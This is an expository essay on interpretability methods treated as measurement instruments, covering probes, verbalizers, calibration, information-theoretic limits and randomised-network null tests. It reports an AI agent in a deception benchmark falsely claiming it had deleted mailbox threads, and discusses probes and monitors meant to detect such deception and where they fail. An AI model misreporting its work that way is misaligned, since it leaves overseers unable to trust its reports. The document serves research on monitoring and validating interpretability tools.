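# Validity of interpretability methods as measurement instruments

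## What does it mean to treat an interpretability method as a measuring instrument?

Interpretability research studies how a trained model turns its input into its output. Engineers design the procedure that trains a neural network, but they do not choose the billions of numbers it produces, and those numbers come without labels. Researchers have therefore built methods that convert something inside a network into a form people can read, such as a heat map, a score or a paragraph of text. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. A model can behave well in tests for the wrong reasons, so developers would like to look inside it and check, for instance, whether it has just made a statement that it internally represents as false.

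Anyone who makes such a check is using the method as an instrument, a comparison researchers have drawn for a decade. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced small classifiers, called probes, that read a network's internal states. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many locations in the network at once, and trained them separately from the model so that measurement would not disturb it. The comparison was an aid to intuition. Taking it literally would require establishing why a probe's readings can be trusted, as someone once had to do for thermometers.

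### What the methods take in and put out

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it. Attention modules bring in information from other tokens, and blocks called multilayer perceptrons transform the list at each position. An activation is the numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input, and the target model is the model under study. Reading an activation entry by entry rarely works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, explains that a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human.

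A saliency map shows which parts of an input influence one of a model's outputs. The method computes how sensitive that output is to a small change in each pixel or token, and displays the result as a heat map. The map does not show what the model does with the influential parts.

A probe takes an activation and outputs a score for one property the researcher chose beforehand, such as a word's part of speech. The researcher builds the probe by training a small classifier on activations from labelled examples. In the simplest version, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses as a baseline, the probe multiplies each entry of a token's activation xⱼ by the matching entry of a learned weight vector w, adds up the products, and averages the sums over the text's n tokens: score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ.

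A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the same kind of activation but needs no labels. It is a second network trained to rebuild an activation h from a few "features" in a large dictionary. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z holds the feature strengths, D(z) is the rebuilt activation, and the last term penalises using many features at once. The SAE outputs a short list of active features, and a person or an automated pipeline then names each one by inspecting the texts that activate it most.

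Circuit analysis works by intervention. In activation patching, the researcher replaces one component's activation during a run of the model with a value from another run, and records how much the output changes. After many replacements, the researcher has a diagram, called a circuit, of the components and connections that matter for a behaviour.

Activation verbalizers describe activations in prose. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt so that the model continues with words about it. LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations. Natural language autoencoders train the verbalizer together with a second model that reconstructs the activation from the description.

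### Indications and outcomes

All these outputs are states of the instrument, which philosophers of measurement distinguish from knowledge about the object. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, uses the word *indication* for the final state of an instrument after a run, such as a pointer position, digits on a display, or marks on a questionnaire. A measurement *outcome* is a knowledge claim about the object, often of the form "quantity Q associated with object O has value q with uncertainty U". The corresponding terms for interpretability are *reading*, the raw output of a method, and *claim*, the statement about the target model that a researcher infers from that output. The *measurand* is the property that the measurement should determine.

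A glass thermometer shows how much lies between the two. Suppose that it stands in a pan of water and the top of its liquid column is 124 millimetres above the bulb. That is a fact about the thermometer. Suppose further that its maker once put it in melting ice and in boiling water, and found the column at 40 and at 180 millimetres. The temperature then follows from

T = 100 × (124 − 40) / (180 − 40) = 60 degrees Celsius,

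but only on several assumptions. One concerns the instrument: the liquid must expand evenly between the two marks. Others concern the object. The thermometer must have had time to reach the temperature of the water, and the water near the bulb must be as warm as the rest. The environment matters too, since water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at the coast, and a maker who ignored this would have put the upper mark in the wrong place. The assumption about even expansion is less innocent than it looks. The physicist Ernst Mach pointed out in 1896 that different fluids expand at different rates which are not proportional to one another, so two thermometers can agree at both marks and disagree in between. To find out which fluid expands evenly, one would seem to need a thermometer already, a circle that confronts every new measure.

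Tal and the metrologist Luca Mari are among the proponents of the model-based view of measurement, which centres on this inference. On this view, a measurement consists of a concrete process, in which object, instrument and environment interact, and an abstract model of that process built from simplifying assumptions. The model yields a *calibration function*, which relates the possible values of the quantity, the possible indications, and outside influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* quotes Mari's conclusion that a measurement result is "meaningful only in the context of a metrological model". The same indications can therefore support different outcomes, depending on which influences the model includes and what it assumes about noise.

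The account keeps measurement from being arbitrary by setting two requirements. First, the assumptions must cohere with background theory about the quantity, which gives some assurance that the instrument measures the intended thing. Second, outcomes must agree across different instruments, environments and models, which makes it reasonable to attribute them to the object rather than the apparatus.

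Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, apply this point to neural networks. Their "Principle 0", which underlies their other principles, is that researchers should ask how much of an interpretation depends on how they measured before they infer any mechanism. Activation patching is one of their examples, because its results can vary with the procedure for corrupting the input and the metric for scoring the output. Two laboratories could patch the same component of the same model and report different degrees of importance without either making a mistake.

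### One probe score, from reading to claim

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents for deception by giving them everyday tasks in simulated applications and putting them under pressure, for example by limiting how often they can query a service. It then compares each agent's report to the user with the record of what the agent did. In one task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota while cleaning a mailbox, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The benchmark counts this as *falsification*, an explicit claim that the execution record contradicts.

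The researchers then ran the transcripts through another model, the open-weight GLM-4.7-Flash, and recorded its layer 27 activations on the agent's text. They trained a logistic-regression probe on these activations to detect falsification, using labels from a language model that had judged each transcript against the record. The probe scores every token of the agent's text, and the highest token score is the transcript's score.

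Suppose a new transcript receives a score of 0.93. This reading means only that a weighted sum of GLM's activations was large at some token. Even this reading depends on the choice to take the maximum across tokens rather than the average. One false sentence in a long transcript would hardly change an average, but taking the maximum gives a long transcript more chances to score high by accident.

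To convert the probe's score into a probability, we need to know how the probe behaves on labelled cases. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.979, which means that a randomly chosen positive case outscores a randomly chosen negative one about 98% of the time. But when they set the threshold so that only 2% of neutral turns triggered a false alarm, the probe detected 56.8% of the positives. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 18.9%.

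If 0.93 lies above the 2% threshold, the two rates hold for new cases, and one case in ten contains a falsification, then among 1,000 cases the probe flags about 57 of the 100 with a falsification and 18 of the 900 without one. A flagged case therefore contains a falsification about 76% of the time. If only one case in a hundred contains a falsification, that figure falls to 22%, even though the probe's reading is the same, because the assumption about the environment has changed. The assumption that a higher score means stronger evidence also needs checking. With falsifications in one case in ten, moving to the stricter threshold lowers the share of flagged cases that contain one from 76% to 68%. That drop may be an accident of the sample, but it would not be visible from the raw score.

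How well the probe's score supports a claim depends on whether the claim is about the transcript, GLM, or the agent that wrote the transcript. Given the assumptions above, the score can support the claim that a transcript contains a false report. The claim that GLM represents the report as false needs more evidence, since the probe may respond to some feature of wording that tends to accompany false reports. The score offers very little support for the claim that the agent knew it was lying. The agents were other models, and their activations were not part of the experiment, so this claim requires assuming that the agent and GLM represent the situation alike. Zhang and colleagues keep to the modest end of this range, calling the probe evaluation preliminary and presenting it as a test of whether GLM's representations can support monitoring.

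### Validity, reliability, calibration and ground truth

*Validity* is the degree to which readings support the claim drawn from them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) contrasts two accounts of where validity lies. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom attributes it to the instrument, on the grounds that the measured property causes the readings. The measurement theorist Michael Kane attributes it to the interpretation of a score. Kane's way of speaking is more useful for interpretability, because the falsification score supports one claim far better than another, and asking whether the probe is valid in general would be pointless. Borsboom's causal requirement still applies to many particular claims. For example, the score is not evidence about a model's representation of falsehood if nothing about that representation affects the score.

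*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. A thermometer that is always off by three degrees is reliable, but claims about the temperature that take its readings at face value are invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a psychological questionnaire can fit a statistical model well and give repeatable results even though no one has settled what it measures.

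*Calibration* means establishing how readings relate to values of the measurand, usually with cases whose values are known. Melting ice and boiling water are such cases for a thermometer. The neutral turns only partly calibrated the falsification probe, because honest reports about a failed task are not neutral, and the probe's false-alarm rate could be higher on them.

Interpretability methods need calibration more than most household instruments do, because their failures can be harder to see than a thermometer's cracked bulb. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) documents six cases from one research programme in which a measurement failed by returning a plausible number instead of an error. For instance, on models that apply a normalisation step in an unusual order, a method for crediting effects to single attention heads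 could overstate a head's contribution threefold, and a researcher could mistake the inflated score for a discovery.

*Ground truth* is the correct answer, known independently of the method under test. In the mailbox task, the application's log shows whether the agent deleted any threads, and neither the agent's report nor the probe can alter it. The labels used to train the probe are a less direct source of ground truth, because a language model judged whether each discrepancy was material and misleading. For some claims, such as whether the agent meant to mislead anyone, the simulated mailbox contains no record that could settle the question.

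### What there is to measure

That last gap touches an old dispute over what measurements measure. The physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations for measuring it. Under this view, called *operationalism*, length measured by ruler and length measured by timed light pulses are two quantities, "length-1" and "length-2". Bridgman allowed scientists to use one name as long as the two procedures agree within experimental error, but warned them to recheck the agreement whenever they extended the concept to a new domain. *Realists* reply that a rod has a length whether or not anybody measures it, and that a procedure only estimates that length. They can explain why different procedures so often agree and why scientists speak of accuracy and error, which are defined relative to a true value. Strict operationalism has trouble explaining the agreement,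 and also the error, since an operation that defines a quantity cannot get it wrong.

The dispute between operationalists and realists rarely affects the result when the concept is "length", but it does when the concept is "deception" or "belief". Zhang and colleagues define deception by observable reporting and explicitly leave out the agent's intent, an operational definition that is sensible for a benchmark. Another team might train its probe on statements that a model makes when instructed to lie. An operationalist would treat these as two different concepts of deception, and would want evidence before treating a score for one as a score for the other. A realist would say that both probes are meant to detect some internal state that produces misleading reports. This position is bolder because it could be false. There may be no such state, or there may be several with little in common.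 Anyone who claims that a probe has found what a model "really believes" is taking the realist position, and needs to argue that the network contains something for the probe to be right or wrong about.

When an instrument is learned, it is easy to overlook the need to define what it measures. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) points out that temperature is defined independently of any particular thermometer. A probe's weights, however, depend on its training examples and labels, and different training choices can produce different mappings from activations to numbers, each acceptable by the usual standards of machine learning. Calling the output a "deception score" gives no reason to prefer one mapping over another. A cautious researcher would state the operational meaning of "deception" when using the word, and would give it a broader meaning only as different procedures turn out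 to agree.

### What separates a thermometer from an opinion about heat

In the blog post *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth criticizes a common proposal for automating interpretability, in which people inspect parts of a network and write down what they see, and another network is then trained to produce such explanations. Wentworth imagines applying the same method to heat. People would stick their fingers into many things and report how hot each one is, and a network would learn to reproduce their reports, but it would clearly not be a thermometer.

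Wentworth argues that automating human judgement leaves out two things a thermometer provides. First, a thermometer gives a single number, which people understand in the same way and can compare with other numbers, whereas verbal reports are ambiguous. Second, people can use the number to make predictions. If the thermometer reads higher for X than for Y, then X will cool and Y will warm when the two touch, nearly every time and in a wide range of settings. In his view, most of the instrument's value comes from someone having noticed this pattern, and automating human judgement skips that step.

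By this standard, today's methods fall short in different ways. A probe has the simple output, but the falsification probe was trained on a judge's labels, which makes it worryingly similar to the network trained on finger reports. It isn't a pure case of the same problem, because the judge had to cite the execution record. Activation verbalizers don't have even the simple output, but they can describe things that nobody thought to ask about. Circuit analysis relies on interventions, which are closer to the contact between X and Y, but the outcome of an intervention has to hold across many inputs before it resembles a law.

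In the comments on the post, Davidmanheim objected that weight and temperature can be measured coherently because physicists understand the laws that govern them. Measuring alignment, meaning roughly whether an AI system pursues what people want, would first require a clear understanding of something like all of human values. Wentworth replied that he had not proposed to measure alignment in particular, and that "we do not get to choose the ontology", meaning that some things are natural to measure and researchers have to discover which. Davidmanheim accepted this and concluded that measures of things that are not natural to measure will degrade more when people or training procedures optimise for a good score.

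The philosophers of social science Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt discuss concepts such as poverty, which have too many aspects for a single scale to capture and need several indices together. Deception may be another such concept, and Zhang and colleagues in effect treat it as one by using separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation.

Another commenter defended the finger reports, arguing that asking people is the best measure available if the quantity of interest is *perceived* temperature, and that alignment may resemble perceived temperature more than actual temperature. A reply in the same thread objected that nobody knows quite what human reports measure, so nobody can tell how an imitation of them will behave in cases that people could not have judged themselves. This is a serious defect for interpretability, because the cases that matter most for safety are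 those in which a model does something its overseers cannot easily see.

Wentworth's contrast is too sharp as history, though. Thermometry began with crude rankings of things from hot to cold. Tal, following the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, describes how early instruments refined the existing concept of temperature, which then made better instruments possible. Nineteenth-century scientists relied on detailed experiments to choose air as the standard thermometric substance, comparing how well thermometers with different fillings reproduced their results. Probes trained on human or machine judgements could be the start of a similar sequence, but they still lack equivalent experiments.

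## When does a reading tell us something about the model that we did not already know?

The simplest test is whether a method's readings give anyone a reason to revise their beliefs about the model. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees would fail this test, and so would one that displayed the weather forecast, even if the forecast was usually right. The second failure is harder to notice, and it matters more in interpretability because a method's readings may only repeat information from the input text, which researchers already have.

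### How much information a reading carries

Metrologists, who study measurement and its standards, borrowed a way to quantify this from communication theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Ludwik Finkelstein thought of instruments as "information machines" and expressed the information that a reading y conveys about a state x as

log [ p(x | y) / p(x) ],

where p(x) is the probability of the state before the reading and p(x | y) is its probability afterwards. If the reading leaves the probability where it was, the ratio is 1 and the information is zero. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and one bit corresponds to a doubling of the probability.

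The *likelihood ratio*, p(y | x) / p(y | not x), is how often the reading y occurs when the state x is present, divided by how often it occurs when x is absent. It describes the instrument and does not depend on how common the state is. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the state after a reading are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of a model's deceptive answers and 5% of its honest ones, and 1% of all its answers are deceptive. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so a flag raises the odds of deception from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15%. Among 10,000 answers, the detector flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones.

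Most flagged answers are therefore honest, but the flag is still quite informative. It raises the probability of deception from 1% to 15%, which provides about 3.9 bits of information, compared with 6.6 bits for certainty that the answer is deceptive. If half of all answers were deceptive, the same flag would raise the probability to 95% but provide only 0.9 bits, because there would be less left to learn. A 15% probability is useful for deciding which transcripts to read first, but a developer who wants to shut down an agent at every flag needs a much higher one.

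Luca Mari warned that the analogy between measuring and communicating is limited. An engineer can know exactly which message a sender transmitted without checking the received signal, but nobody can know the state of an object that precisely without measuring it. Calculating the 90% and the 5% in the example requires some other way to tell which answers were deceptive.

### When the reader already has the text

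The calculation above started from a base rate. A person who examines a model usually has much more to go on, including the full prompt and often the answer. To tell them something new, the reading has to improve on what they could infer from that text.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen describes measurement as locating an object in a smaller region of the states that theory allows. For a claim about a model, the relevant possibilities are the different models that might have processed the same text. A reading is therefore informative about the model only if it would tend to differ for a different model given the same input. Suppose an ordinary model and one fine-tuned to place the Colosseum in Madrid both process the words "The Colosseum stands in". If a verbalizer outputs "Rome" for both, its reading is true of the world but has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not help tell the models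 apart. If it outputs "Madrid" for 60% of activations from the altered model and 2% of those from the ordinary one, that reading has a likelihood ratio of 30 in favour of the altered model. Researchers can extend this comparison by randomising a network's weights.

The general form of this condition is *conditional mutual information*. Let M be the fact about the model that we want to know, R the reading, and T the text. Then

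I(M; R | T) = Σ p(m, r, t) log [ p(m | r, t) / p(m | t) ].

This is Finkelstein's quantity with both probabilities conditioned on the text, averaged over all possible outcomes. It measures how much the reading reduces uncertainty about the model, on average, for someone who has already taken the text fully into account.

The benefit a monitor can get from reading a model's written reasoning is limited by how much information the reasoning adds about the monitored property beyond the prompt. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) proved that an ideal monitor with the reasoning is at most √(2I) more accurate than an ideal monitor with only the prompt, where I is the added information in natural-log units. If I is 0.005, accuracy can rise by at most ten percentage points. A real monitor may gain less, since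 it may fail to extract all of that information.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, extends the argument to verbalizers and adds that a model's activations follow from its weights and its input. Anyone who knew the weights and could carry out the computation would therefore learn nothing from the activations that they could not work out from the text. Activations can add information only for someone who does not know the weights, because they carry traces of the weights, such as a disposition that fine-tuning put there. Developers have the weights on file, so on a strict reading of the mathematics they could learn nothing new from any interpretability method.

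The solution is to count only information that a reader can use. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that an encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted version, although a reader without the key can use only the decrypted one. They define information relative to a family of functions that the reader can apply, such as linear classifiers. Their method trains one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline plus the activation, then takes the difference in performance. They tested this on the language model RoBERTa, with word identity as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from that of a probe on the activation alone suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. When both probes received the baseline, the results showed that only the part-of-speech information already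 available from the word itself faded. With the input text as the baseline, the same procedure would estimate what a reading of a model adds.

### A baseline that sees only the text

The comparison is especially important for activation verbalizers, because their readings are fluent statements about the same subjects as the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for two methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. They call information *privileged* if it can be obtained by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The term also appears in the dispute over whether models' reports about themselves draw on anything outsiders lack.

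The first method, Patchscopes, inserts the activation of a single token into each layer of an untrained verbalizer in turn. With Llama 3.1 8B this produces 32 outputs, and the verbalizer is scored as correct if any of them contains the right answer. The second method, LatentQA, fine-tunes the verbalizer and gives it the activations of every token at one layer. Earlier papers had evaluated both methods on six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a product's maker. For instance, the target model processes a passage that mentions paella and the Balearic Islands, and the verbalizer has to name the dish's country of origin.

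Li and colleagues added a baseline that receives no activations, in which the same language model is prompted with the original passage and the question. On Llama 3, average accuracy was 0.64 for the tuned verbalizer, 0.38 for Patchscopes and 0.64 for the text-only baseline. On Ministral 8B, the figures were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68. The tuned verbalizer beat the baseline in some categories, such as athletes' sports with Llama (0.84 against 0.76), and lost in others. The Patchscopes average is unsteady. It rose to 0.49 on Llama when the jobs ran one after another instead of in parallel, but that is still below the baseline.

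The verbalizers never saw the passage, so their correct answers must have depended on the activations. To test whether the passage could be recovered from the activations, Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. Given the activations of all tokens at layer 15, it recovered the benchmark passages almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts. They then gave the reconstructed passages to an ordinary Llama model, which again answered about 64% of the questions correctly. Reconstruction from a single token's activation was much worse, and the resulting answers matched those of Patchscopes on only about half the tasks. The experiment shows that a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge, but not that verbalizers actually work this way.

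The verbalizer's answer may also come from the question it is asked. In one test, the target had processed a passage about a New Zealand coin, and the question suggested that the official currency must be the shekel. The tuned verbalizer replied that it "is indeed the Shekel".

### PersonaQA: giving the two models different knowledge

In most of these tests, the same model served as target and verbalizer, so both had learned the same facts. To separate what the target had learned from what the verbalizer had learned, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target on facts about 72 invented people. Each person had six attributes (a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game), and other language models wrote 500 biographies and interviews about each person for the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues then gave the target only the words "My name is" and a name, and asked the verbalizer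 about that person's attributes.

The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the first, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, the attributes are shuffled, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, the names and attributes are made up. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table gives accuracy with Llama 3, averaged over the six attributes.

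| Version | Text-only baseline | Patchscopes | Tuned verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most of the verbalizers' apparent success in the first row came from guessing a nationality from a name. The contrast with the baseline was greater for Ministral, where the tuned verbalizer named the right country for every person and the baseline did so for 3%. After shuffling, the verbalizer's accuracy on countries was 1%. The baseline could have guessed from names too, but it used up its 20-token limit on polite opening phrases. A text-only baseline is therefore a weak safeguard when it answers in a different style from the method under test.

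Li and colleagues also scored the readings of the shuffled target against the *unshuffled* answers. The tuned Llama verbalizer's readings of the country matched those answers 94% of the time and the shuffled answers that the target had learned 3% of the time, so it was reporting the stereotype. Patchscopes seems to have done better on shuffled sports and board games, scoring 0.24 and 0.27, but an ordinary model that got 32 guesses from the text alone scored 0.19 on both.

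In a further test, the researchers reversed the roles, teaching facts about the made-up people to the verbalizer but not to the target. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero. The tuned verbalizer scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute. Some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses from a memorised list, since each attribute had at most ten possible values here, but those were not read from the target either.

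These results show that a high score on the older benchmark's six kinds of factual question cannot support a claim about the target's knowledge, because a reader with the text and no access to the target does as well. They are weaker evidence about the methods. To avoid the zeros in the last row of the table, a verbalizer would have had to spell out words like "Zephyrball" that it had never encountered. It is also unclear how much of the information was in the target's activations. The target could usually complete a sentence about a person's country or favourite food, so the facts were in its weights, but it would not necessarily retrieve someone's favourite board game on reading "My name is". In an extended version of the made-up set, linear probes on the target's activations reached only 0.18 to 0.38.

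The shuffled version is fairer because its answers are ordinary words. If the activations held little besides the name, the name was the best information available to the verbalizer. The problem was then that it still produced an answer, worded as confidently as when the activations contained evidence for one.

### Readings that do depend on the model

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the best evidence that verbalizers can do more. They trained verbalizers on about a million examples from a wider range of tasks, including predicting the text before or after an activation. They took all the training activations from original models and tested the verbalizers on fine-tuned copies. On a rebuilt PersonaQA with 100 people and shuffled attributes, accuracy on open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14%, and it was 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5.

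A second test used 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Its training included no activations from these copies, and the word was not in the text, so the correct answers are hard to explain unless the oracle got information about the model from the activations. The conditional information in these readings is above zero, even though most are wrong.

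The information may still not be privileged in Li and colleagues' sense, because an auditor can also question the model. For example, the auditor can start a message with "The secret is" and let the model finish it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles matched or beat the best such black-box method on two of three secret-keeping tasks. On the third, an auditor would have done better without reading the model's internals.

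The oracles also answer when they have no basis for an answer, so a user cannot tell the 21% from the rest. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of attaching a confidence to each answer, again using secret words. When the auditor can list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one works best. For free-text answers, the best measure was how often twenty sampled answers agreed, and tuning it took only five labelled secret words. A user could use this confidence to estimate p(x | y) for a particular answer instead of applying the average accuracy to all of them.

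The most direct check is to hold the input fixed and change the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a check, using verbalizers to describe how the activations of various fine-tuned models differed from those of the original. Each fine-tuned model had its own target word, and the researchers counted how often that word appeared in descriptions of the other models. Target words rarely did, except for a few generic ones. With Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that had nothing to do with books, although its hit rate on the book model alone would have made it look like one of the method's best results. Its likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 / 0.4 = 2.5, even if it appeared in every description of the book model.

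### Useful without being privileged

A defender of verbalizers could accept all of this and reply that a reading can be useful without being privileged. A book's index saves readers time even though it contains nothing that the pages lack. Someone responsible for a million transcripts cannot read them all, so a short description that led them to the right ten would be valuable even if it drew only on the text. Hewitt and colleagues' example of an encrypted document supports this point, since decryption makes information usable without adding any.

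The reply is right, but it means that a verbalizer that describes the text has to do better than a language model that reads the text. Denamganaï made this comparison with natural language autoencoders on conversations between users and chatbots. For each conversation, a generator wrote a short true account and several versions with one or two claims altered. A language-model judge then had to rank the true account first, using either the transcript or the verbalizer's description of one activation near the end of the conversation.

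The descriptions identified the topic of a conversation fairly well. When the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, the judge preferred the right account to a given alternative 86% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 50% by chance and 97% with the transcript. The descriptions fell much further short of the transcript on altered details. The judge scored 0.56 with a description of an unrelated conversation, because the wording of the accounts contained slight clues, and 0.62 with the right description. The right description thus closed only 12% of the distance to a perfect score. For Gemma 3 12B it closed 26%, whereas the transcript closed nearly all of the distance. For facts that the transcript settles, no description of an activation can contain more than the transcript does, and these descriptions contained much less that the judge could use.

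Karvonen and colleagues gave an auditing agent their oracle's description of how a fine-tuned model's activations differed from the original's, and asked the agent what the fine-tuning had done. The agent typically identified the domain, such as risky financial advice, and did slightly better than agents using black-box methods. They found that an oracle could also detect hallucinations, but simple prompting worked well too, and they suggest that the extra complexity may not be worthwhile for some common problems.

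The case for reading a model's activations is strongest when the transcript can't answer the question, and Denamganaï tested one such case. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option D. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, which Denamganaï confirmed by running Qwen without it, and sometimes it pointed to the option Qwen would have chosen anyway. The two kinds of transcript look alike. A monitor that knew the right answers could still score well without any information about Qwen, by blaming the hint whenever it pointed to a wrong one. Denamganaï therefore also scored the monitors on sets in which every hint was wrong. A linear probe could distinguish the two cases from the activation. The verbalizer's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them closed at most 8% of the gap to a perfect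 score. An investigator who used those descriptions to choose which transcripts to read would have had little reason to pick the ones in which the hint had changed the answer.

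## Does the method also report findings where there is nothing to find?

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. Functional MRI divides the brain into small blocks, called voxels, and records a signal related to blood oxygen in each. The researchers compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. The difference was statistically significant in 16 voxels, and a cluster of these lay inside the salmon's brain cavity.

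The researchers had made the error on purpose. They counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce such a large difference less than once in a thousand times. They tested 8,064 voxels, so in a fish with no brain activity they should have expected

8,064 × 0.001 ≈ 8

false positives. If the voxels were independent, the chance of finding none would have been 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or about 0.03%. In practice neighbouring voxels resemble one another, partly because the analysis smooths the image, so false positives come in clumps. That makes 16 an unremarkable total. It also means that requiring active voxels to form groups of at least three gave little protection.

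The remedy is to make the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the tolerated error rate by the number of tests. With 8,064 voxels and an overall rate of 5%, the threshold for each voxel is 0.05 / 8,064, or about six in a million. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections, and no voxel passed either, even at a tolerated error rate of 25%. Every major software package offered such corrections, but in the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 out of 260 papers in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had not used one.

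The salmon served as a *null model*, a system known to lack the property being measured, so the method should find nothing in it. A null model lets researchers measure the false-positive rate that a likelihood ratio requires, instead of assuming it. Null models are easy to build for neural networks. Unlike a neuroscientist studying a brain, anyone with a network's weights can replace them with random numbers and rerun the whole analysis.

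### Sentiment in an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes such an experiment with the language model BERT. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers that each output 768 numbers per token. That makes 9,216 numbers, slightly more than the number of voxels in the salmon. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through an untrained BERT with random weights and averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens. They then looked for correlations between the main directions of variation in each layer and whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they do not expect these correlations to remain significant after such a correction.

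They also trained a simple probe on each layer, and it predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than guessing. This success probably has a different cause. An untrained BERT turns each word into a random list of numbers, but uses the same list every time the word appears. The averaged activations therefore still depend on whether the sentence contained "wonderful" or "dreadful", and a probe can learn the difference. The relationship the probe found is real, but it doesn't show that BERT works out the sentiment of a review.

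The researchers distinguish four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- *Estimation error* covers results that arise by chance or shift with the random seed, the dataset or the settings. The uncorrected correlations belong here.
- *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
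- A *mismatch between estimand and claim* occurs when the measured quantity is not the one that the claim is about, as with the sentiment probe.

Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and null models expose many mismatches. But null models do not remove non-identifiability, which the researchers consider the deepest of the four.

### Testing against randomised networks

Their proposed test replaces the usual comparison with random guessing. The researcher chooses a statistic T, such as a probe's accuracy, and computes it for the trained network. Next, the researcher creates B randomised networks with the same architecture, applies the same method to each, and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

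p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high) / (B + 1).

The added 1 counts the trained network among the draws. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 networks, so a p-value of 5% or less would occur at most 5% of the time. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and with 100, it is 0.0099.

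The researchers ran the test on three probing tasks, using 100 randomised networks for each. On the film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but no layer differed significantly from its randomised counterparts. On parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from theirs.

The third task was to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name, using activations from the language model Pythia-160M. The researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that the network assigns to tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the output of the last random layer accounted for about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, by about 25 standard deviations at the end of the network. The trained layers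 had therefore learned something about geography, but much of the information the probe could extract was already in the embeddings.

The result for film reviews does not show that BERT lacks a representation of sentiment. The trained network's advantage over the randomised ones was growing in the later layers, and a larger experiment might have confirmed it. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, warn neuroscientists about the same inference. They argue that treating every brain region below the threshold as having no effect amounts to confirming the null hypothesis, which a significance test cannot do.

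Testing each layer separately also brings back the multiple-comparisons problem from the salmon study. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers would require a p-value of at most 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004, which takes at least 239 randomised networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each randomised network requires only one test, so it takes fewer randomised networks.

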